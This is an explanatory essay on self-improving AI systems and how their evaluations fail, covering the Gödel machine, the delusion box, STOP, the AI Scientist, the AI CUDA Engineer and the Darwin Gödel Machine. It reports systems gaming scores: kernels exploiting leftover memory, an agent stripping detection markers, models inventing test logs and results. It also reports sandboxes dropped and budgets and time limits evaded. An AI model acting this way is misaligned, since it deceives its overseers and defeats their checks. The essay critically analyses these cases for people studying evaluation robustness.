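Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r*(*τ*) the reward at time *τ*, *t* the present time and *T* the end of the machine's lifetime. *E* is an average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution *μ* that describes how the environment behaves.

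The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. Some describe the machine's hardware, including how each instruction changes its memory. Others specify the resources that computation uses, the inputs that count as reward, and how the environment may respond. The rest are standard axioms for arithmetic and probability, a description of the initial software, and the utility function. Because the axioms describe the machine's own code, the machine can prove theorems about what would happen if that code changed.

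The proof searcher runs many small programs that construct proofs. It gives each a share of the running time that depends on a probability assigned in advance, usually higher for shorter programs, and repeats the search with larger and larger allowances. The programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording a value observed in memory, so an invalid step cannot enter. They also write a candidate replacement program, called *switchprog*. The search is for a proof of the following statement, for some future time *t*₁:

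$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

When a proof ends in a statement of this form, a routine called *check* makes sure that *t*₁ is not too close. It then changes a bit in memory from 0 to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*, which may replace all the software, including the proof searcher. The initial program has no other way of setting the bit or starting *switchprog*.

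The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of further search, because a machine that does not switch goes on searching. This makes the inequality harder to satisfy. Suppose that a rewrite would add 10 units of reward over the machine's life, while waiting for a better one would add 15 on average. The rewrite is better than the present code, but the inequality is false, and if the axioms are true, no proof of it exists. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, meaning that starting it now has higher expected utility than waiting for any alternative that the search might produce later. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent.

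### What the proof leaves open

A lucky score on ten test lists could not by itself trigger a rewrite in the Gödel machine, which needs a proof about expected reward. Schmidhuber argues that this requirement also prevents the machine from installing a bogus utility function with huge rewards, unless the change is provably useful according to its present function. Lenat had put a safeguard in code that Eurisko could not modify, whereas the Gödel machine has no protected software and relies on the rule that even a change to the proof requirement must first satisfy that requirement.

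But the utility function can be wrong. If it rewards the machine for each list that a faulty checker accepts, and returning zeros is the quickest way to pass, the machine may be able to prove that it should return zeros. The proof would be valid even though the lists would remain unsorted. In an extreme case Schmidhuber mentions, the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to act faster, and this is an improvement by its own utility function. Schmidhuber treats this outcome as a feature of "uninteresting environments".

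The axioms can also misdescribe the world. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two bits of memory are both 1. The example assumes that only outside inputs can change those bits. If a hardware fault could also set them, a formally valid proof could predict the wrong reward. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and proposes a version that reasons with probabilities, but those probabilities would then have to be right. Inconsistent axioms would be worse, because in standard logic they imply every statement, including that a ruinous rewrite is useful.

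Even when the axioms and the utility function are sound, the proof requirement makes the machine ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber describes no working implementation, and he leaves open which theorems a practical version should start with. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, is named after his design but uses test scores instead of proofs.

### Agents that can rewrite their own observations

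A utility function based on reward signals has a weakness if the agent can control those signals. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device called the delusion box that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. According to the *Delusion Box* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about an agent's control of its reward channel.

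Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to think a delusion box sufficiently likely, and that the rest of the world cannot read the program in the box. In the first part of the paper, they assume that nothing can alter or destroy the agent. They call most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs.

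The simplest case is an agent that maximises reward, where reward is part of what it observes and ranges from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it can expect more than *P*. If it does not, it can expect less than 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*), even on the generous assumption that it would receive full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better at the latest when

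$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. The threshold rises with the average reward the agent expects from behaving honestly, but if that average is below 1, the agent will still cheat once it is confident enough that the box exists.

The argument also applies to an agent with a goal, if the goal is defined by what the agent observes and the agent prefers to reach it sooner. In the model, each extra step halves the value of success. If faking the right observations takes three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box as soon as it gives the box more than a 1 in 128 chance of working. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations will also use the box, to feed itself a sequence it can predict perfectly.

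The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it has written itself, so constant use of the box would defeat its purpose. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the most suitable for the real world, but it would have no particular reason to sort lists or do anything else its designers need.

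They then allow the environment to read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Because the box already supplies full reward, the only remaining threat is a change to the code that operates the box.

Ring and Orseau point out in a footnote about the Gödel machine that a proof requirement would not stop any of this. If utility is observed reward, and using the box raises observed reward, then a rewrite that uses the box is an improvement by the machine's own standard, and a proof of that would be correct.

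The argument does not cover agents whose utility depends on the state of the world rather than on their observations. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed such an agent, which calculates utility from its model of the environment. If the model includes the delusion box, the agent can predict that faking its observations would not change the outside world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but acknowledges that it needs an accurate model, and gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

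## The first language-model systems: STOP, the AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer, 2023 to 2025

Eurisko's changes to its control code never worked, and GenProg's random edits seldom produced a correct repair. Large language models are much better at proposing changes. They have learned from a great deal of human-written code, so their edits often run and sometimes help. They can also read a description of the score they are supposed to raise.

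STOP, the AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer show what happened to evaluation in early language-model systems. None of them retrained its language model. STOP rewrote the program that directed its model, so strictly speaking it was the only one of the three that improved itself. The AI Scientist edited research code and judged the resulting papers, while the AI CUDA Engineer evolved fast code for graphics processors. Both ran large parts of the same self-improvement loop.

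### An improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts from a short program called the improver. The improver receives code that solves some task, a utility function that scores the code, and access to a language model. It prompts the model for several rewrites, scores each one, and returns the best. For instance, given a slow sorting routine and a speed test, it should return a faster routine.

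Because the improver is also a piece of code, the researchers could give it to itself to improve. For this they needed a score for improvers, and they used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces. Let *D* be a collection of tasks, each with a utility function *u* and a starting solution *s*. The score of an improver *I* that uses the language model *L* is then

$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

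They call this the meta-utility. In each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution to be improved and the meta-utility as the score, and whatever it returns becomes the next improver:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\; I_{t-1},\; L)$$

The researchers wrote the scoring code. An improver could call this code and read a description of it that left out the individual tasks. The selection of a winner was less well protected, because the lines that compared the candidates and returned the best one were part of the improver, and any round could rewrite them. An improver that selected badly would also select its own successor. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, the loop could select improvers that returned their input unchanged, and progress then stopped.

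The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each item is a string of ten bits, and its label depends on whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on 50 held-out instances rose over the first few rounds in five independent runs, but it fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model.

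Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them, by margins ranging from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a set of logic puzzles. They had chosen this improver for its results on the parity puzzle, so lucky selection explains little of its success on the other tasks, and STOP's gains were at least partly real.

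### An accuracy of more than 1000 per cent

The first version of the parity score divided the number of predictions that matched the true labels by the number of test items. Some rewritten code returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the evaluator calculated an accuracy of over 1000 per cent.

The likely cause is a convenience feature of NumPy, the numerical library that did the counting. When NumPy compares a column of numbers with a row, it compares every entry in one with every entry in the other. Thirty predictions and thirty labels then give 900 comparisons instead of 30. If half the labels are ones and half are zeros, each prediction matches 15 labels whether it is a one or a zero, which makes 450 matches. Dividing by 30 gives an accuracy of 1500 per cent.

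In this example random guesses score as well as correct answers, so a loop that selects on the score can't use it to find better answers. The evaluator mis-scored unexpected outputs without any tampering, as the checker did when it accepted a row of zeros. The impossible score could alert the researchers to the fault, much as the 999 could alert Lenat. If the scoring code had capped accuracy at 100 per cent, the same fault would have looked like a perfect solution.

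Similar mismatches appeared in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote programs for mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator ran them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, described the exploits in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and others altered their input or global variables. Novikov thinks that testing a model's code by running it is especially prone to such exploits, because the code has many ways to interfere with the program that runs it.

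### Lost budgets and a dropped sandbox

STOP limited how often an improver could call the language model and the utility function. The researchers did not strictly enforce these limits at first, and most generated programs kept to them anyway. But the programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the loop selected them. The first improver also contained the limits as written instructions, which later versions often left out for the sake of "simplification". At least one program tried to create a new connection to the model with larger limits.

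This broke a limit but was not necessarily gaming, since the extra computation may have produced better solutions. The limits were written in the code that the loop revised, and versions that ignored them scored higher. Zelikman and colleagues therefore moved the limits out of that code and into the description of the utility function.

The researchers also measured how often the models bypassed a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops a program from affecting the rest of the computer. They added a sandbox setting to the first improver, had each model write 10,000 independent rewrites, and searched the text of the rewrites for signs that they turned the sandbox off or went around it. GPT-4 did this in 0.42 per cent of its rewrites and GPT-3.5 in 0.12 per cent. With a warning not to change the setting, the rates were slightly higher, at 0.46 and 0.17 per cent, but the increases were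 not statistically significant. When the generated code included a reason, it was usually efficiency.

Although such rates are low for a single rewrite, a loop that drew 500 rewrites at GPT-4's rate would have about an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one that dropped the sandbox. However, the experiment measured only what the models proposed, not what a loop would keep. Selection would favour the unsafe rewrites if removing the sandbox raised their scores, and would otherwise neither favour nor penalise them. A text search can also miss a disguised case or flag a harmless one.

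### From an idea to a reviewed paper

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a system it had built with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia to carry out whole research projects in machine learning. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a small working experiment, such as training a language model on the works of Shakespeare. A language model proposes changes to the experiment and rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature and discards ideas too close to existing papers.

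A coding assistant called Aider then edits the experiment script and runs up to five experiments. If one fails or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It keeps notes on the results and uses them to write a paper in the format of a machine-learning conference. An automated reviewer based on GPT-4o then scores the paper. The whole process cost less than 15 dollars per paper.

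The system is designed to run in a loop, adding reviews to an archive that can guide later ideas. In the reported runs, however, the researchers ran the work in parallel, so the system generated ideas without waiting for the reviews. The review scores therefore had no effect on what it did next. These runs provide evidence about the reviewer's quality, but they cannot show what happens when a system optimises against the reviewer.

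### The edited time limits

The AI Scientist became known for three incidents. In one run, the experiment script launched a new copy of itself, which led to so many processes that a person had to step in. In another, the script saved the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the AI Scientist paper, report that one edit changed the limit from two hours to four. Sakana AI described the system in 2024 as "modifying and launching its own execution script" to increase its chance of success.

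A reader of the released code objected to this description. Aider had edited the experiment script, which was the file it was asked to edit. In the released version, a separate program runs the script and enforces the time limit, and Aider is not asked to touch that program. The released prompts contain no instruction to leave time limits alone. The prompt may also explain the relaunch. It mentions a command that will run after each change and adds that the change must use this command format, which a model could easily take as an instruction to put the command into the script.

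The objection leaves some questions open. The timing code in the published image of the edit does not match the released code, whose experiment scripts contain no time limit. An earlier version of the script probably had one, but outsiders cannot tell whether a comment marked it as fixed, or whether another program was also enforcing a two-hour limit, in which case the edit would have had no effect. The researchers' descriptions of the sandbox also differ. Their 2024 paper admitted to "minimal direct sandboxing", but their later account to Dharna and colleagues described a controlled sandbox.

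On this evidence, lengthening the time limit was at most evasion of a constraint. It was not gaming, because it did not falsely raise any measured score and the extra hours would have gone into a real experiment. If the model could not have known that the limit was a rule, even "evasion" is too strong, and the edit was a poor but natural response to a timeout error. The relaunch and the checkpoints were mistakes that did not help the system by any measure. Whatever the model had been told, a limit offers little protection if it is in a file that the system is supposed to edit, as the STOP researchers had already found with their budgets.

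Lu and colleagues report a clear case of gaming in their language-model experiments, which scored a small model on how well it predicted the next character of a text. A few of the system's ideas leaked information about later characters into the prediction, so the small model had partial access to the answer. Its score improved although it had not become better at predicting text, and the resulting papers reported impressive but false results.

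### A reviewer that reads only the paper

The automated reviewer worked only from the text of the finished paper. It could not see the figures and did not run the code, so it could not detect a leak that the paper did not mention. It also relied on the write-up being accurate, and some write-ups were not. One paper described a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 per cent improvement, although lower was better on that measure. An early version of the instructions required the system to include ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. When it had not run any, it sometimes made up a whole table of results. The researchers largely fixed this by telling it to report only results it had observed.

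To test the reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with the real ones for 500 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, in 2022. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. The reviewer scored 0.65. Human reviewers scored 0.66 in an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, that measured how well they agreed with each other.

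Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, tested a later reviewer on papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training. Balanced accuracy was 0.66, and they described the reviewer as performing on par with people. But the automated reviewers made different mistakes from human ones:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected | Accepts out of 10 good papers | Accepts out of 90 weak papers |
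|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 17% | 52% | 5 | 15 |
| Automated, 2024 version (papers from 2022) | 0.65 | 31% | 39% | 6 | 28 |
| Automated, 2026 version (papers from 2025) | 0.66 | 52% | 17% | 8 | 47 |

The last two columns apply the measured error rates to an imagined batch of 100 papers, 10 of which deserve acceptance. About one in four of the papers that human reviewers accept would be good, compared with about one in seven of those the 2026 reviewer accepts. The rates may differ for machine-written papers, since both tests used papers written by people. A system that learned from its reviews would presumably produce many weak papers early on, and a reviewer that wrongly accepts half of them would be a poor guide to which ones to build on.

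The 2024 reviewer showed little sign of favouring papers written with its own model, GPT-4o. In all three research areas, it gave papers written with Claude Sonnet 3.5 a higher average score, and the researchers agreed with that ranking when they read the papers themselves. Its scores were also low, averaging from 2.0 to about 4.1 depending on the model and area, while accepted papers at NeurIPS typically score around 6. It gave the paper that Lu and colleagues examined in detail a 5 and rejected it.

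Lu and colleagues claim, based on the highest of these scores, that the system can produce papers the reviewer judges to be above a top conference's threshold. The runs produced 290 completed papers, and only one group of 38 papers included a score of 6. The highest of 290 noisy scores is likely to overstate its paper's quality, just as the best of several equal sorting routines looks better than it is. Lu and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints of promising ideas.

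The system's judgement of novelty was probably weaker than its reviewing. Each model assessed its own ideas, and GPT-4o passed all 51 in one research area. *AI Scientist v2*, a course page, reports that an independent evaluation by Beel and colleagues found that the system often labelled established concepts as novel, and that 42 per cent of experiments failed because of coding errors. This is second-hand, but the failure rate fits the original results. Of the 146 ideas that Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed as novel, 83 led to completed papers, so 43 per cent did not.

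### Model judges inside the search

The later version of the AI Scientist relies more on its own judgement. It can write its starting code from scratch, and it explores many experiments at once as branches of a tree. GPT-4o helps choose which branch to extend. At the end of each of four stages, a language model picks the most promising result as the starting point for the next. Unlike the review scores in the 2024 runs, these choices determine which work continues, so if the model picks a result that only looks good, all the later experiments build on it.

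In the 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues also used the automated reviewer to measure progress. Its scores rose with newer language models and with more computing time per paper. The papers may well have improved, but newer models also write more convincingly, and the reviewer is given little except the writing. Human scores for the same papers would help separate the two explanations.

With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three papers written by the new version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where the human reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, and the researchers judged none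 of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

The workshop result is better evidence than the automated scores, because the system could influence the human reviewers only through the papers. But people filtered the system's output at each stage, so the result shows what it could produce when people did much of the selection, not how well it judges its own work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* describes how the team looked through the generated papers and submitted the three it thought best.

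### Kernels that did no work

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Neural networks run on these processors, so faster kernels make models cheaper to train and use. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, then evolved the results for speed. The evaluator checked that each kernel gave the same output as the PyTorch version and compared their running times.

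Sakana claimed that the system had found kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported. The company counted 186 of 250 tasks as successfully optimised, but claimed a median speed-up of only 1.52 times.

Within days, users of the social network X found that some of the kernels did not work as claimed. One, who posts as main_horse, tested them and found that the system had got around the correctness check. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report republished by Kowatek, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. Outsiders could test the kernels themselves because Sakana had released them.

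Sakana confirmed the problem in a statement reproduced on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*. Sakana credited main_horse and said that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

The statement does not explain the exploit, but it fits a pattern that Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab describes in *KernelBench v0.1*. The lab maintains KernelBench, the set of tasks on which Sakana tested its kernels. In this pattern, the evaluator first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. The program then frees that block. When the candidate kernel allocates memory for its output, it receives the same block, with the old answer still in it. The evaluator then reads the correct answer from the block, even though the kernel has computed nothing.

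If the PyTorch version of an operation takes a millisecond and a kernel that does nothing returns in ten microseconds, the evaluator records a speed-up of 100 times. The slower the original operation, the larger the false gain. A kernel that does the computation can't match this speed-up, so an evolutionary search that finds an empty kernel will keep it and derive new kernels from it. A few such cases can produce very large maximum speed-ups while hardly changing the median. Sakana did not say in its statement how many kernels were affected, so it is unclear how much of the reported speed-up of 1.52 times would remain without them.

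If the exploit followed the lab's pattern, this was a flaw in an unaltered evaluator, because the kernel only benefited from an answer that the evaluator had left behind. According to Novikov, FunSearch went further and tampered with the evaluator, finding where the correct answer was kept in memory and changing it to one that was easier to produce. Clearing the memory before each run would stop the empty kernel, but not a program that can write to the evaluator's memory. The remedy for such a program is to run it in a separate process and compare the outputs outside that process.

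### The correction and the revised benchmark

Sakana apologised to its readers, said that it had made its evaluation code more robust, and promised a revised paper. Its statement gave no corrected speed-ups. The revised paper is *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). According to the abstract on Sakana AI's page, existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test kernels under too few conditions. The paper introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests speed and correctness across more varied scenarios.

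Varying the test conditions exposes kernels that are correct for only one set of inputs, like the sorting routine that failed on long lists. But some shortcuts give the right answer on every input, so a test of correctness will not catch them. The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that just call a library function, and programs that contain a new kernel but never use it. To catch these, somebody has to read the code or record which functions it calls.

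A later paper, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), treats such results more cautiously when comparing new systems with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest, until one passed or none remained. This review matters most for the fastest entries, because kernels that skip the required computation rank highest by speed. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* has since measured how often gaming occurs in kernel optimisation, using tests that the agents could not see.

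## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, 2025 to 2026

The AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer both worked on code other than their own. An overlapping group at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI then applied a similar search to the agent itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code and scores each new version on programming tasks. They test the changes because they consider the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required impossible in practice.

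Each new version of the agent uses the same language model and differs only in its harness. The first version was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, and the editing tool could change a file only by overwriting all of it.

### The archive and the choice of parents

The hypothetical sorting program kept its best routine and threw the others away. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. In the main experiment, about half of the new versions met that condition. They go into an archive, and in each round the system draws parents from the archive at random. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

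$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below that of the weaker agent. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible.

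The archive lets the search recover from changes that lower the score at first. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A loop that accepted only higher scores would have dropped both.

The agents could not edit the code that maintained the archive and chose the parents, just as Eurisko could not edit the protected code that Lenat added after H59. Zhang and colleagues, however, attribute their restriction to a limited computing budget and suggest that later versions could let agents modify this code too.

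### A diagnosis with the tests in view

In the experiments, after the system had chosen a parent agent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, decided what to change, although Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as analysing its own logs. Following a fixed prompt, o1 read the agent's code and the log of a task the agent had failed, then proposed one improvement, written as a software feature request. The parent agent implemented the request in a copy of its own code.

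For SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, the diagnosing model also received the failed task's private tests and their results. The agent had no access to these tests while solving tasks, but a diagnosis might have carried hints about particular answers into its code. The prompt asked for improvements that were not specific to any repository or issue, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the logs and changes by hand. They also published the changes along the best agent's lineage, which helps others check for such answers.

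Those changes look like ordinary engineering. One let the agent view part of a file by line number. Another let it replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file, and it would be hard to hide the answer to a test in such a tool. Later versions made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and used a language model to choose the best result.

The multiple attempts complicate the comparison because they use more computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the first one, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They did not compare the agents at equal cost, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more attempts.

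### From 20 to 50 per cent

SWE-bench consists of reported problems in open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code to fix the problem, and the fix is checked with a set of tests. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers six programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing a solution in one file.

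Testing every agent on every task would have cost too much. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranked in the top two of the archive went on to another 140.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system, with these results:

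| Version of the system | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved (selection subset) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. In this version, the search still produced new agents, but the original agent made all the edits, even after better agents had been found. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore did not require agents that were better at modifying themselves, although the remaining 11 points suggest that such agents helped.

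That comparison needs some caution, because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated 22,000 dollars, which explains why they did not repeat it. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much luck contributed to the 11-point difference.

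Luck alone cannot explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent. For an agent that solves half the tasks, the random error on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. If 40 equally good agents attempted those tasks, the luckiest would score about 8 points too high on average. The 50.0 per cent is still probably a little too high, because the system selected agents on the same tasks used for the final score.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the subset used for selection. The full benchmark has 225 tasks, including the 50 in that subset. If the best agent solved the same 19 of those 50 again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29 per cent. The subset score overstated the improvement, but the best agent still solved roughly twice as many tasks as the first on the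 full benchmark, and most of those tasks had played no part in its selection.

### What the SWE-bench score can support

The SWE-bench result has no equivalent check on the full benchmark, and its tasks were less varied than one might expect from the name. Of the first 60 tasks, which every serious candidate had to attempt, 35 came from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation. An agent suited to those two projects had the best chance of reaching the larger test.

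Zhang and colleagues also note that language-model training data probably includes SWE-bench. A model that appears to work out a repair may therefore be reproducing one it memorized. Since the same model powered the first and last agents, memorization alone would not raise the score. But a better editing tool might help the agent turn a partly memorized repair into a working one, and that part of the gain would disappear on bugs that were not in the training data.

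A faulty test that rejects correct repairs lowers the scores of good and bad agents alike, so it makes the benchmark a poor measure of absolute ability but does not necessarily produce a false rise in scores. A false rise is more likely when the improvement loop can read the tests, because a diagnosis can then steer the agent towards arbitrary details that a faulty test requires. For both reasons, the score of 50.0 per cent is weak evidence of how many real bugs the agent could fix, and stronger evidence that the last agent was better than the first.

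The best evidence for a real improvement comes from testing agents on a benchmark they did not evolve on. Zhang and colleagues took the agent evolved on SWE-bench and ran it on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. It did almost as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The reverse test showed a much smaller gain. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent, which is about the difference chance could produce on 200 tasks.

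The gains also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, and the initial agent solved 19.0 per cent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0 and 23.0 per cent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely outperformed the initial agent on other models, scoring 33.3 against 32.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8 against 35.6 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

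Zhang and colleagues conclude from these tests that the improvements generalise across models. This is true of the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent's gains of about one point suggest that most of its changes compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini. Those changes did improve the agent when it ran on o3-mini, so the result is a narrow success rather than an example of gaming.

### Test runs that never happened

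The best-known failure of the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from a separate experiment. It began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the SWE-bench agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote a log of six passing tests that had never run. It explained what each test had supposedly verified and gave a reason for the short running time of 0.001 seconds.

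Sakana AI's account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes this as the system hacking its reward function. That description does not fit the main experiments well, because SWE-bench ran its own tests on the finished code and an invented log could not raise the score. The log probably did harm, because it became part of the model's input and the model went on as if its changes had passed the tests.

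The researchers then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a way to stop agents from fabricating tool use. They ran it for 150 rounds with a new score that measured how well each agent avoided this. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, on the assumption that an agent that fabricated tool use in one would probably do so in others. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of fabricated tool use and, once it had achieved that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

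To help detect invented tool use, a few lines of the agent's code wrote special markers into the log next to the name, input and result of every tool that really ran. These log entries became part of the model's later input, and the model tended to imitate them. A hidden function searched the text that the model itself had written and counted a tool use as invented if it found a marker there.

### The missing markers

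Two agents from this run scored well. Agent 96 reached 1.67 with changes that partly addressed the problem. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage.

Agent 114 had not solved the problem. Its last modification replaced the marked log entries with a new structure that recorded the tool's name, input and result without the markers. When a model imitated these entries, its output lacked the markers that the checking function searched for. The model could still invent tool use, but doing so no longer lowered the agent's score.

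The agent could not see the checking function while modifying itself, and its instructions prohibited changing the markers. But the agent's own code wrote the markers, so the agent could alter the function's input. Altering that input is a form of evaluator tampering, like H59's false entries in Eurisko's lists of discoverers.

The published change does not show what led to it. A comment in the new code describes the edit as using a structured format instead of text markers, which could come from routine tidying as easily as from an attempt to avoid detection. In either case, the edit broke an explicit instruction and the score rose falsely.

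Zhang and colleagues traced the cause through the recorded lineage, which stores every change between an agent and its ancestors. This was quick because they had only two modifications to read. Sakana AI also credits the lineage and says the problem was easy to detect in this case. Detection would have been harder if the change had been one of dozens, or if the score had risen only a little.

The paper includes the altered code, which is strong evidence that this happened, but the evidence of how often it happens is weak. The paper documents one agent from one run, and Sakana AI writes that the markers disappeared "in some cases" without giving a number. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when they did not hide the checking function, but they give no counts.

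A more secure design would have kept the record of tool use outside the agent's control. A separate program could have logged every command that ran, and the checker could have compared that log with the tool use reported in the model's output. Agent 114's change would then have made no difference. Hiding the checking function was not enough, because the markers in the agent's own code revealed where the checker got its information.

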